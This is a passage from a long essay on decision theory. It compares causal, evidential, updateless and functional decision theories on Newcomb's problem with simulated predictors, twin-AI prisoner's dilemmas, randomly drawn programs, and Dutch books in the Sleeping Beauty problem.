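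As in Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. The agent can stop wavering only when its credence that it will bet on the Yankees is 1/3, and so its credence that they will win is 2/3. It then values each bet at $0, even though it is certain to lose either $1 or $2.

After "you will win", both bets are ratifiable. An agent that is sure it will bet on the Yankees expects to gain $1 and thinks it would lose $1 if it switched. For the Red Sox, both amounts are $2. If the agent follows the rule of choosing the best stable option, which Schwarz and Neal used to get a sensible answer from CDT in Newcomb insurance, it bets on the Red Sox, as Mary does. CDT therefore earns its $0.70 a game only if the agent does not combine what Omega says with what it knows about itself.

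An agent following UDT avoids the difficulty by choosing before Omega speaks. Always betting on the Yankees earns $0.70 a game on average, and always betting on the Red Sox loses $0.70, so the agent always bets on the Yankees. It does so even when Omega says "you will lose" and it knows that it is about to lose $2.

### "Will I be right?" and "what is true?"

Arntzenius also uses the baseball bets without any predictor, to show how an agent can go wrong by dividing up the possibilities badly. If the agent asks "who will win the game?", the Yankees are the better bet. If it asks "will I win my bet?", the Red Sox seem better, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing one costs $1 instead of $2. The mistake is to use the same chance of winning for both bets, when it is 90% for the Yankees and 10% for the Red Sox.

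In Newcomb insurance, the same kind of question is safe. An agent that asks "was Omega right?" can assign 90% to "yes" whether it takes one box or both, because Omega is equally accurate in either case. Taking one box and betting on Omega then pays $125 if Omega was right and loses $75 if not, which gives the correct average of $105. The question "what did Omega predict?" causes trouble because its answer is correlated with the agent's choice. An agent can safely reason from "I will be right" only if that is equally likely whatever it does.

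Omega's announcement to Mary makes this test harder to apply. Once she has heard it, her chance of winning is the same for both bets, either 1 or 0, while the result of the game seems to vary with her choice. Her question passes the test within that one decision but fails it across the whole series, because how she bets affects which announcement she hears.

Arntzenius advises agents to divide up the possibilities in a way that is not correlated with their acts, but only in normal cases. In Newcomb's problem, he still thinks an agent should reason from the contents of the opaque box and take both boxes, even though the contents are correlated with the agent's choice.

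## How should an agent choose if it may be the predictor's simulation?

The causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent is the person in front of the real boxes, who chooses too late to affect what is in box B. If Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation of the agent, the simulated agent also believes it is in front of the boxes, and its choice determines whether Omega puts $1 million in box B. An agent that can't tell which of the two it is therefore has a causal reason to take one box. Neal made this argument in 2006. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested the idea a year earlier, and thought it let him collect the million without believing that the future affects the past.

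In his 2026 paper, Neal adds that Omega must use a simulation to be almost always right. It could reach moderate accuracy by sorting people into categories, but someone's choice may depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, Omega would have to measure the participant's brain and the room in great detail and simulate both.

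Physics may not allow a simulation accurate enough to predict the participant's decision. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of the participant's state, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy would be enough. Neal suspects that a conscious simulation is possible in principle, but that simulations of some people would often choose differently from the people themselves. He treats predicting computer programs, which anyone can copy exactly, as a separate problem, since the standard one is about how humans should choose.

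Neal adopts a functionalist view of the mind, on which a system is conscious if its internal states play the right roles, whatever it is made of. A simulation detailed enough to predict the participant would then be conscious and have much the same thoughts as the participant. It also could not know that it was a simulation. If it knew, it could take one box so that Omega filled box B. The real participant, knowing that he was real, could then take both boxes and prove the prediction wrong. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that simulation was the ideal way to predict a choice, and suggested building an atom-for-atom replica of the chooser. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed such methods without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

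### What one box is worth in each role

As in Neal's simulated version of Newcomb insurance, the agent gives each role a credence of 1/2 and wants the real participant to do well. The table shows what the real participant receives.

| | Agent is real; simulation takes one box | Agent is real; simulation takes both | Agent is simulated; real participant takes one box | Agent is simulated; real participant takes both |
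|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every column. Within each role, however, the advantage of one box is the same whatever the other instance does. An agent following CDT therefore needs only its credence in each role:

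1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent takes one box, however accurate Omega is. One-boxing is also the only ratifiable act, because the sum doesn't change as the agent becomes more certain of what it will do.

For an agent following EDT, its own choice is also evidence about the other instance's choice. The two choices match with probability R, so the values are:

Take one box: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

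Take both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000

The difference is $999,000 × R. With R at 0.99 this is $989,010, almost twice the figure under CDT.

The figures differ because an agent following CDT counts only what its own choice brings about. There are two instances, and if both take one box instead of both taking two, the real participant gains 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. An agent following EDT counts its own contribution and adds the good news about the other instance, which takes one box with probability R if the agent does and 1 − R if the agent doesn't:

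$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R.

If R is 0.5, the agent's choice gives no evidence about what the other instance chooses, and both theories favor one box by $499,500. EDT recommends one box whenever R is above zero, rather than only above 0.5005 as in the standard Newcomb problem, because if the agent is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill the box.

Neal uses this result against a common argument for EDT. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when Omega is nearly infallible. If Omega could be that accurate only by simulating the participant, CDT also recommends one box, so the intuition favours neither theory. Neal concedes that someone could deny that this is Newcomb's problem, because the participant is supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty. On that definition, he says, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is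 impossible.

### Three simulations and a majority vote

If its simulations are imperfect, Omega might run three of them and go with the majority. Suppose that each of the four instances, three simulated and one real, randomly takes one box with probability p. The probability that at least two simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 tries. The average payoff is then $1,000,000.08. The randomising gains about 17 cents from the times when the real participant takes the extra $1,000, and loses about 8 cents from the very rare times when two simulations take both boxes. If only one does, the other two outvote it.

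Neal also checks that an instance would be willing to randomise at this rate. Its credence that it is real is now 1/4. If it is a simulation, its vote matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, so the agent is willing to choose at random. If the agent is more likely than that to take one box, taking both looks better, and if it is less likely, taking one looks better.

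Some arguments for one-boxing rest on the idea that the real and simulated participants are the same person and must choose alike. Neal says the eight cents refute this idea. It can help if the instances act differently, but all four use the same p. An agent following FDT chooses as if setting p for every instance, so it would pick the same value and earn the same eight cents.

Under the formula, it is also stable for all instances of a CDT agent to take both boxes, which is a less welcome result for CDT. When p is zero, the advantage of taking one box is −$250, so an agent that is sure the other three instances will take both boxes will do the same, and the real participant gets $1,000.

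The trouble is worse if the simulations are identical. Suppose that Omega runs one deterministic simulation three times, as a check against hardware faults, and the agent is certain that the other instances will all choose alike. Its own vote then can't change Omega's prediction, and taking both boxes is worth $250 more whatever the others choose. An agent following CDT therefore takes both and gets $1,000. If Omega had run a single simulation, the agent would have taken one box and got the million. Even a small chance that the other two simulations disagree, anything above 1 in 3,000, makes one box the better choice again. Still, CDT's recommendation can depend on how Omega counts votes, even if the counting method doesn't affect how well Omega predicts.

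### Does the simulation have to be conscious, and does it have to care?

The credence of 1/2 matters least when there is only one simulation. An agent with credence s that it is the simulation prefers to take only one box if s × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true if s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

This leaves a lot of room for doubt about whether the simulation is conscious. Neal mentions the possibility that it is a "zombie", a system that behaves like a person but has no experiences. An agent that knows it has experiences would then know that it is real, and Neal thinks it should take both boxes. Someone as sure of being real as Schwarz is would also do so. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulation is conscious, and divides that 1% equally between the two roles. Its credence that it is the simulation is then 0.5%, and the advantage of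 one box is

0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000 = $4,005.

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should divide its credence among instances of itself, as the debate over Sleeping Beauty shows, but the main answers all put its credence that it is the simulation well above 0.1% here.

An agent that knows Omega can simulate it might also wonder whether any real participant exists. Neal sets this worry aside, though he thinks it would be a major concern in practice. The possibility does not change which act is better, because neither choice earns anything if nobody is there to collect the money.

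The argument depends much more on whether the simulation cares about the real participant. Omega will presumably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses, so it will never spend the money. If it cares only about itself, it loses nothing by taking both boxes, and the agent should choose as if it were real. Neal agrees that CDT then recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one. But a little concern for the real participant is enough to change CDT's recommendation. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, the simulation needs to value a dollar for the real participant more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

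Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation to care less than that about someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially since it might be that person. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. Who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble them, should not care about their own future self either. The comparison is imperfect because a person's future self will remember making the choice, whereas the real participant will never remember having been the simulation. Someone could therefore care about their future self but not about the real participant.

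The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that selfishness of this kind is perfectly consistent, and that decision theorists do not usually tell agents what to want. He imagines an agent that is 99% sure that both instances will take both boxes, and that cares only about money it will receive itself:

Take one box: 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × (0.01 × $1,000,000) = $5,000

Take both boxes: 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000) = $5,500

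Taking both boxes has a $500 advantage whatever the agent expects the other instance to do. Neal's argument therefore shows that CDT recommends one box to agents who care about each other in a certain way. That may satisfy defenders of CDT, but it does not answer critics who think a selfish agent should also take one box.

### Carlsmith's twins

Carlsmith's main case against CDT involves no predictor. In it, the authorities make a perfect copy of a deterministic AI system and place the two far apart. Each is in a simulated room with a whiteboard and receives exactly the same inputs as the other. Each cares only about getting money for itself, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000.

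Two copies of a deterministic program that must cooperate or defect face the same payoffs as the psychological twins. The psychological twins only think alike, but the two copies must do the same thing if their inputs are identical. If one copy writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the other's. Neither copy could make the two boards differ, even if someone offered it $10 million to do so.

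An agent following CDT nevertheless considers what would happen if the twins chose differently. Suppose it is 99% sure that its twin will keep the $1,000. It then calculates:

Send the million: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Keep the thousand: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The agent keeps the thousand, and so does its twin. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure, since an agent that sends the money is certain to receive $1,000,000. He thinks that defecting against an exact copy is crazy, and that the agent controls what its twin does despite having no causal influence on it.

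An agent that follows CDT will keep the $1,000 even if it doesn't know which twin it is, because keeping the money looks better from either room. Carlsmith also considers a case where each twin knows which it is, because the authorities have given one a blue hat and the other a red one. The authorities could even change one twin's values so that the two want different things. Carlsmith thinks that each twin should still send the money as long as their choices remain closely correlated.

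Neal discusses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and reaches the opposite conclusion. Alice and Sue are embezzlers who have each arranged to send the other $1 million from their employer. Each then learns that she can cancel this payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Neither cares at all about the other. If Alice thinks that people like her tend to choose alike, her own cooperation is evidence that Sue will cooperate. EDT recommends cooperating if this evidence is strong enough, and the threshold is as low as in Newcomb's problem. Neal still thinks that she should defect. He suggests that people who disagree object morally to the embezzlers' complete lack of concern for each other.

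This explanation does not work as well for Carlsmith's twins, because each would send the money entirely for its own benefit. Neal also argues that if embezzlers from one population were paired at random, those who cooperated would do $1,000 worse on average than those who defected. Among pairs of exact twins, however, every twin that cooperates gets $1,000,000 and every twin that defects gets $1,000. A causalist can reply that the cooperators were lucky to have twins who cooperated, just as two-boxers say that one-boxers were lucky to have been predicted to one-box. But no twin could have benefited from following the causalist's advice to defect.

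Another possible reply depends on whether a program and an exact duplicate in an identical environment are two conscious beings or one, which Neal leaves open. If they are one being, its decision might count as a cause of both payments, and CDT would then recommend sending the money. The coloured hats rule out this reply because they give the twins different experiences.

Carlsmith has two further doubts about rescuing CDT with simulations. First, Omega might predict well without simulating anyone, by studying people's genes or watching others who are very similar. Second, his wish to take one box doesn't come from being unsure whether he is real. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money. He tries bluffing, changing his mind at the last moment and choosing by the number of letters in a sentence, but box B is full every time he takes it alone and empty every time he takes both.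 When the real boxes arrive, he expects to feel that he already knows what each choice will get him.

Carlsmith admits that this argument is most persuasive if Omega has a very detailed model of him, because people choose erratically when nothing is at stake. This supports Neal's view that only a simulation could predict such behaviour. The practice rounds may therefore be convincing only where CDT also recommends taking one box, at least to agents that care about the real participant. They offer no such help with the twins. Carlsmith concludes that CDT is wrong but is unsure which theory should replace it.

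### The Lucky Omega problem

Omega builds its simulation to resemble the agent, but in *Lucky Omega Problem* the resemblance is accidental. A programmer writes a general-purpose program, the Agent, that tries to maximise the programmer's utility, and submits it to Omega. Omega then draws another program, X, at random from an enormous set. The Agent is truthfully told whether X has the same code as it does, while X is always told that their code is the same, whether or not it is. The two programs then play a prisoner's dilemma on the programmer's behalf. The programmer gets nothing if only the Agent cooperates, more if neither does, more again if both do, and most if only X does. Although a match was extremely unlikely, the Agent is told that X has the same code.

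An earlier version, *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, has the same structure but uses Newcomb's payoffs. Omega runs the randomly drawn program as if it had matched and uses its output as the prediction. The submitted program, which knows whether there was a match, then chooses which of the real boxes to take. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating.

Suppose the submitted program learns that there is a match. By the reasoning in both posts, a CDT agent that is unsure of its role should think it is almost certainly the drawn program, because the drawn program is always told of a match and the submitted one hardly ever is. It therefore takes one box, to fill the real box. That near-certainty is open to question, because if the agent is certain that the programmer submitted it, a match means there are two instances of it, one in each role, and it should give each role a credence of 1/2. It would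 still take one box, with the same $499,500 advantage as in Neal's calculation.

An agent following UDT considers what the programmer would have wanted before the draw. The programmer's choice of program does not affect what Omega draws, and whatever Omega draws, a program that always takes both boxes does at least as well as any other. A program that takes one box only on a match earns $1,000 less than this if Omega happens to draw that same one-boxing program. The programmer should therefore submit the program that always takes both boxes, and an agent following UDT takes both boxes too.

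With so many programs to draw from, the expected gain is tiny. The stakes are easier to see in one commenter's simplified version, where there are only two programs, B and C, and the programmer submits B. Both programs take both boxes if there is no match. The first two rows below assume, as the commenter does, that B and C do opposite things on a match. The third row shows what happens if neither takes one box.

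| B on a match | C on a match | B's payoff if Omega draws B | B's payoff if Omega draws C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Both boxes | One box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The programmer has to compare the first two rows. Submitting the two-boxing program is worth $500 more, because Omega can still draw the one-boxing program. In the full set, too, every program that takes one box on a match has a counterpart that does the opposite, so submitting a one-boxing program does not make such programs more common.

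FDT recommends one box. An agent following it asks what would happen if its own program gave a different output. C has its own code, so its output need not change when B's does, and the relevant comparison is between the first and third rows. One box then yields $499,500 more. But if C works by running B and reversing its answer, the programmer's comparison is the right one. *Lucky Omega Problem* makes such programs unlikely by having Omega strongly favour simple programs when it draws, since a program that contains another has to be longer.

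The post also considers an agent that sees its choice as linked to the choices of all the programs in the set that use its decision procedure. This agent cooperates because it expects many of them to cooperate with it. Yet every approach that recommends cooperating also implies that the programmer should have submitted a simple program that always defects. If cooperating is right, a crude program can outperform an ideal reasoner even though nobody tried to predict either of them. If defecting is right, an agent should sometimes ignore the fact that another program is certain to make the same choice, because they match only by chance.

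One commenter on both posts argued that the theories disagree because they address different questions. If the programmer assumes that there will be a match, Omega is in effect a perfect predictor, and the programmer wants a program that cooperates. Without that assumption, Omega's draw is independent of the submitted program, so the programmer wants one that defects. The Agent must therefore decide whether to care about draws that did not happen. The commenter did not think any further fact could settle this, but preferred to act on the news of the match because the programmer could have submitted a program that always defects and chose not to. Another commenter thought UDT was right and saw nothing strange about it.

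This diagnosis explains the difference between CDT and UDT but not fully why FDT gives the same answer as CDT. All three averages in the table are ex ante, so an agent can ignore the news of a match and still prefer one box if it compares the first row with the third. The agent also has to decide whether choosing differently would mean that the programmer had submitted a different program or that the same program had given a different answer.

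## How should an agent bet when copies of it face the same offer?

When Omega runs a single simulation, the agent's exact credence about its own role hardly matters, but with other bets it can matter a lot. Philosophers usually study such bets with the Sleeping Beauty problem, which needs no predictor. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, erase her memory of the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking feels the same to her, and she knows the whole plan. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

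Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis argued that Beauty already knew she would wake, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, and they account for most published positions, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026). Adam Elga, who made the problem famous, pointed out that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. He also argued that a Beauty who learns it is Monday should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think it is Monday rather than Tuesday, so she should give all three possible wakings the same credence.

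### Counting the second waking twice

Suppose that at each waking Beauty may take a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $1.50 if it landed heads. The money goes into one account, which she will spend after the experiment, and she is sure that she chooses the same way at every waking. Ex ante, always accepting is worth

1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1.50 = +$0.25.

When she wakes, how much she values the bet depends on both her credence and her decision theory. If she follows CDT, she counts only the $1 that accepting now would win on tails. If she follows EDT, she counts $2, because she treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other waking.

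| | Bet that loses $1.50 on heads | Bet that loses $3 on heads | Largest loss on heads at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | +$0.25 | −$0.50 | $2 |
| CDT halfer | −$0.25 | −$1.00 | $1 |
| CDT thirder | +$0.17 | −$0.33 | $2 |
| EDT halfer | +$0.25 | −$0.50 | $2 |
| EDT thirder | +$0.83 | +$0.33 | $4 |

A CDT halfer gives the second waking no weight, so she turns down the first bet, which is profitable. A CDT thirder accounts for the second waking in her credence, and an EDT halfer accounts for it in what her act implies, so both accept the first bet and refuse the second. An EDT thirder counts the second waking twice. She is 2/3 confident of tails because tails brings two wakings, and then doubles the winnings on tails for the same reason. She therefore accepts the second bet, which loses 50 cents on average.

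The error grows with the number of wakings. If tails led to 100 wakings, Beauty should risk losing up to $100 if the coin lands heads in order to win $1 at each waking if it lands tails. An EDT thirder would risk up to $10,000.

An agent following UDT needs no credence on waking. It uses the ex ante values in the first row, so it accepts the first bet and refuses the second.

### Sure losses for halfers and thirders

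Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, he offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer, whose credence in heads is 1/2, considers both bets fair, and the bookmaker can add a few cents to make her want them. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, and if it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

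Hitchcock's bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty and loses his memory too, so she learns nothing from his offers about what day it is. Joseph Halpern's Dutch book against thirders doesn't meet this condition, because it requires a bookmaker who makes his second offer only on Mondays.

Hitchcock's Dutch book works only against halfers who follow CDT. An EDT halfer expects to lose $20 on tails if she accepts, so she values the waking bet at 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5 and refuses. Frank Arntzenius had already noticed in 2002 that a Beauty who follows EDT should not bet at the odds that match her credence.

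Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, give a Dutch book designed to work whatever Beauty's decision theory, in which the bookmaker tells her that it is Monday before offering the bet. Lewis held that Beauty should then raise her credence in heads to 2/3. Suppose that the bookmaker keeps Hitchcock's Sunday bet and, after telling her it is Monday, offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. The Monday bet looks fair at a credence of 2/3, but with both bets she again loses $5 whichever way the coin lands. EDT does not protect her, because she faces this offer only once. "Double halfers", who keep a credence of 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday, are safe from it.

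Ackermans argues against Lewis's position without bets. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before any waking. While dreaming, she doesn't know the day and has learned nothing about the coin, so she assigns credence 1/4 to each combination of day and coin outcome. If the researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Even if she thinks one day likelier than the other, her credence in heads falls below 1/2 as long as she gave heads-and-Tuesday some credence. A halfer could reply that the rules of rational belief apply only to people who are awake. Ackermans answers that philosophers also apply these rules to teams of scientists, which are never awake.

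Another Dutch book catches EDT thirders. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, starts with a Sunday bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. The bet at each waking loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Beauty loses $5 on heads (15 − 20) and $5 on tails (−15 + 5 + 5). An EDT thirder values the waking bet at

1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0,

so a few extra cents are enough to persuade her. A CDT thirder values it at −$3.33 and an EDT halfer at −$5, so they both refuse.

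Briggs also proved that these last two agents are immune to Dutch books, in Sleeping Beauty and in a range of similar cases. Let C(W) be Beauty's credence in a possible course of events W, leaving aside where she is within it. Let N(W) be the number of times she wakes in W, and X(W) what a bet pays her at each of those wakings. Both agents accept a bet exactly when

Σ_W C(W) N(W) X(W) > 0.

The CDT thirder gets the factor N from her credence, and the EDT halfer gets it from assuming that she bets the same way every time. Both bet like an ordinary agent who bets once in each course of events at N times the stakes. Earlier theorems show that nobody can make a Dutch book against such an agent. Briggs concluded that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. Beauty's bets therefore can't reveal her credence unless we know which decision theory she follows.

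### A choice in a white room as evidence about a black one

The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer found a Dutch book against both EDT halfers and EDT thirders for a case where her information differs between wakings. In this case, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday's waking. One coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black. A second coin determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

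Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin landed on "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another for $24 that pays $33 if that coin landed on "opposite". He makes no offer in a grey room. The table shows her net winnings if she accepts every bet.

| | White, then grey (1/4) | White, then black (1/4) | Black, then white (1/4) | Black, then grey (1/4) |
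|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday's bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +$9 | +$9 | none |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Anyone would take the first bet, which is worth $1 on average. Suppose that Beauty then wakes in a white room. This rules out black-then-grey, and each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. Under CDT, the second bet is worth

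2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2,

and she refuses it. Under EDT, she reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. In the two sequences that contain both rooms, she therefore expects to win $18:

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4.

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she also accepts in a black room.

The argument depends on treating a choice as evidence about choices made on different but symmetric information. The bets are the same in both rooms, and Beauty has no reason to think that the colour of the walls affects how she decides. Conitzer offers a comparison in which we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly. We would expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we knew of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear. A follower of EDT could escape the argument by insisting that white-room choices are evidence only about white rooms,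 but this would be unreasonable if the story included a brain scan showing that colour plays no part in Beauty's decisions.

The evidence doesn't have to be strong. The second bet looks attractive if accepting in the white room raises her probability of accepting in the black room by more than a third, compared with refusing.

Her mistake comes from a selection effect. She wakes in a black room in three sequences, and accepting there loses money only in black-then-grey. Waking in a white room rules out that sequence, so when she considers what she would do in a black room, she counts only the cases where accepting makes money. Before the experiment, she would have valued a policy of always accepting the second bet at 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3. An agent following UDT still uses that figure in the white room, so it refuses.

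The Dutch book doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black room. The sums stay the same. It is less clear that a sure loss shared by two people shows either of them to be irrational, although they want exactly the same thing and each bookmaker can know as little as the twin he deals with.

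Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that Beauty should be a halfer who follows EDT. Among other objections to CDT, Zhang says that it suits choices whose background facts are already settled, whereas on Monday the Tuesday choice is still to come. But CDT's advice depends on whether Beauty can influence the other choice, and the researchers' drug prevents that. Zhang also says that a CDT halfer who foresaw Hitchcock's bets could refuse to join the experiment. She would then avoid the loss only by avoiding a choice she expects to make badly, like the buyer who pays 20 cents to keep away from the seller's boxes.

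Zhang doesn't answer Conitzer's book and seems to accept the credences it needs. In "Technicolor Beauty", a variant from Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees either a red or a blue piece of paper at each waking. If the coin lands tails, she sees one colour on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Zhang agrees that the probability of heads is 1/3 given red and 1/3 given blue, but denies that her credence should be 1/3 before she sees a colour, because red and blue are not exclusive if the coin landed tails. But Conitzer's bets work here too, with heads in place of "grey". If Beauty follows EDT and has a credence of 1/3 in heads after seeing red, she accepts the second bet and loses $2 for sure. John Pittard has proposed a form of halfing on which she would keep a credence of 1/2 and so refuse the second bet. However, Conitzer shows that this proposal gives the usual credences of 1/3 in the coloured rooms,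 where the original book still works.

### Outcomes that cannot happen

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) constructs a Dutch book against CDT thirders, the only group that still seemed safe after these results, in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. This gives an argument against CDT when combined with Hitchcock's book against CDT halfers, and an argument for halfing when combined with Briggs's book against EDT thirders. Korzukhin thinks the problem is that CDT lets an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible.

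An invented case shows how this could happen. At each waking, Beauty may sign a contract. If the coin landed heads, signing costs her $1. If it landed tails, signing at both wakings costs her $1 in total, but signing at only one of them costs $10. Suppose that she is a CDT thirder and is sure that she signs at the other waking, if there is one. Signing now would then save her $9 on tails and cost her $1 on heads:

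2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $1 = +$5.67.

She signs to avoid the $10 penalty, and loses $1 however the coin landed. But she knows that she always chooses the same way at both wakings, so the penalty could never arise, and she would have lost nothing by never signing. A follower of EDT compares losing $1 with losing nothing, and does not sign.

Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case, because the cost of signing at one waking depends on what Beauty does at the other. The case also requires her to start out expecting to sign. If she is sure she doesn't sign at the other waking, signing now would cost her $10 on tails and $1 on heads, so she refuses.

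*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends CDT against losses of this kind by comparing Beauty to one of two agents who each have a box to open. An agent paired with a follower of CDT would have expected to lose $15 if she left her own box shut, so it was not irrational to open it. Similarly, Beauty does better to sign if her other self signs. The defence is stronger for two strangers than for Beauty, because she has no reason to expect her other self to choose differently than she does now.

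### When thirding agrees with planning in advance

Economists and computer scientists treat Sleeping Beauty as a decision with imperfect recall, in which the agent forgets something it once knew. In this setting, an agent that follows CDT and has thirder-style credences never has a reason to depart from a policy that is best when judged in advance.

The simplest case is what *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) calls an additive game, in which the agent's total payoff is the sum of what it gets at each waking. Beauty's bets are additive. She wakes 1.5 times on average, and a CDT thirder values any bet at its ex ante value divided by 1.5. The bet worth +$0.25 ex ante is worth +$0.17 to her at each waking, and the one worth −$0.50 is worth −$0.33, so she accepts exactly the bets a planner would accept on Sunday.

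The result also covers cases where the payoffs are not additive, such as the absentminded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver has to pass two identical intersections on the way home and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second gets him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues at each intersection with probability p, his ex ante value is

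4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3.

Suppose that he has adopted this policy and is now at an intersection. He reaches the first on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so thirder-style credences are 3/5 for the first and 2/5 for the second. Following CDT, he considers changing his behaviour just this once. Turning off is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first intersection, since he would then follow his policy at the second, and 1 if it is the second:

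3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two values are equal, so he has no reason to stop continuing with probability 2/3. Lewisian halfing would give him a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first intersection. Continuing would then seem to be worth 1.67 and turning off 1.33, so he would abandon the best policy.

The thirder's calculation works because it weights each possible position by how often the policy leads there. A small change to the policy changes its ex ante value by the effect of a one-off deviation at each position, weighted the same way. If some deviation looked profitable with these credences, deviating slightly more often would improve the policy, so the original policy could not have been the best.

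The converse doesn't hold. In the contract case, a CDT thirder is content to do whichever it expects to do, sign or refuse, although only refusing is best ex ante. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls a policy with no profitable one-off deviation a CDT equilibrium. Optimisation algorithms are well suited to finding such equilibria. Finding the best policy is much harder, since even telling whether some policy reaches a given value or every policy falls short of it by some margin is NP-complete (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case). *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kinds of equilibrium in games with several players.

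*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares CDT with thirder-style credences to EDT with a form of double halving. The two have the same equilibria in any problem where the agent never meets the same information twice in one run, but only if each choice is evidence solely about choices made on the same information. Conitzer's coloured rooms meet the first condition, because Beauty never wakes twice in a white room. His EDT and CDT agents still bet differently there, because he lets a choice in a white room count as evidence about a choice in a black one.

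Thirding also does not lead a CDT agent to the best policy in Newcomb's problem if Omega predicts without creating another instance of the agent, because the agent then has only one position to consider.

### Staking a share of one's wealth

Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects that most of this literature assumes Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings in dollars. Suppose she can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, once on Sunday and again at each waking. To maximise expected dollars, she should stake everything on tails every time. She would end up with either eight times her money or nothing, and if she kept repeating the experiment, she would be certain to go bankrupt eventually.

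Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead. Let a be the fraction she stakes on tails on Sunday and b the fraction she stakes on tails at each waking. One heads and one tails together multiply her wealth by

(1 − a)(1 − b) × (1 + a)(1 + b)²,

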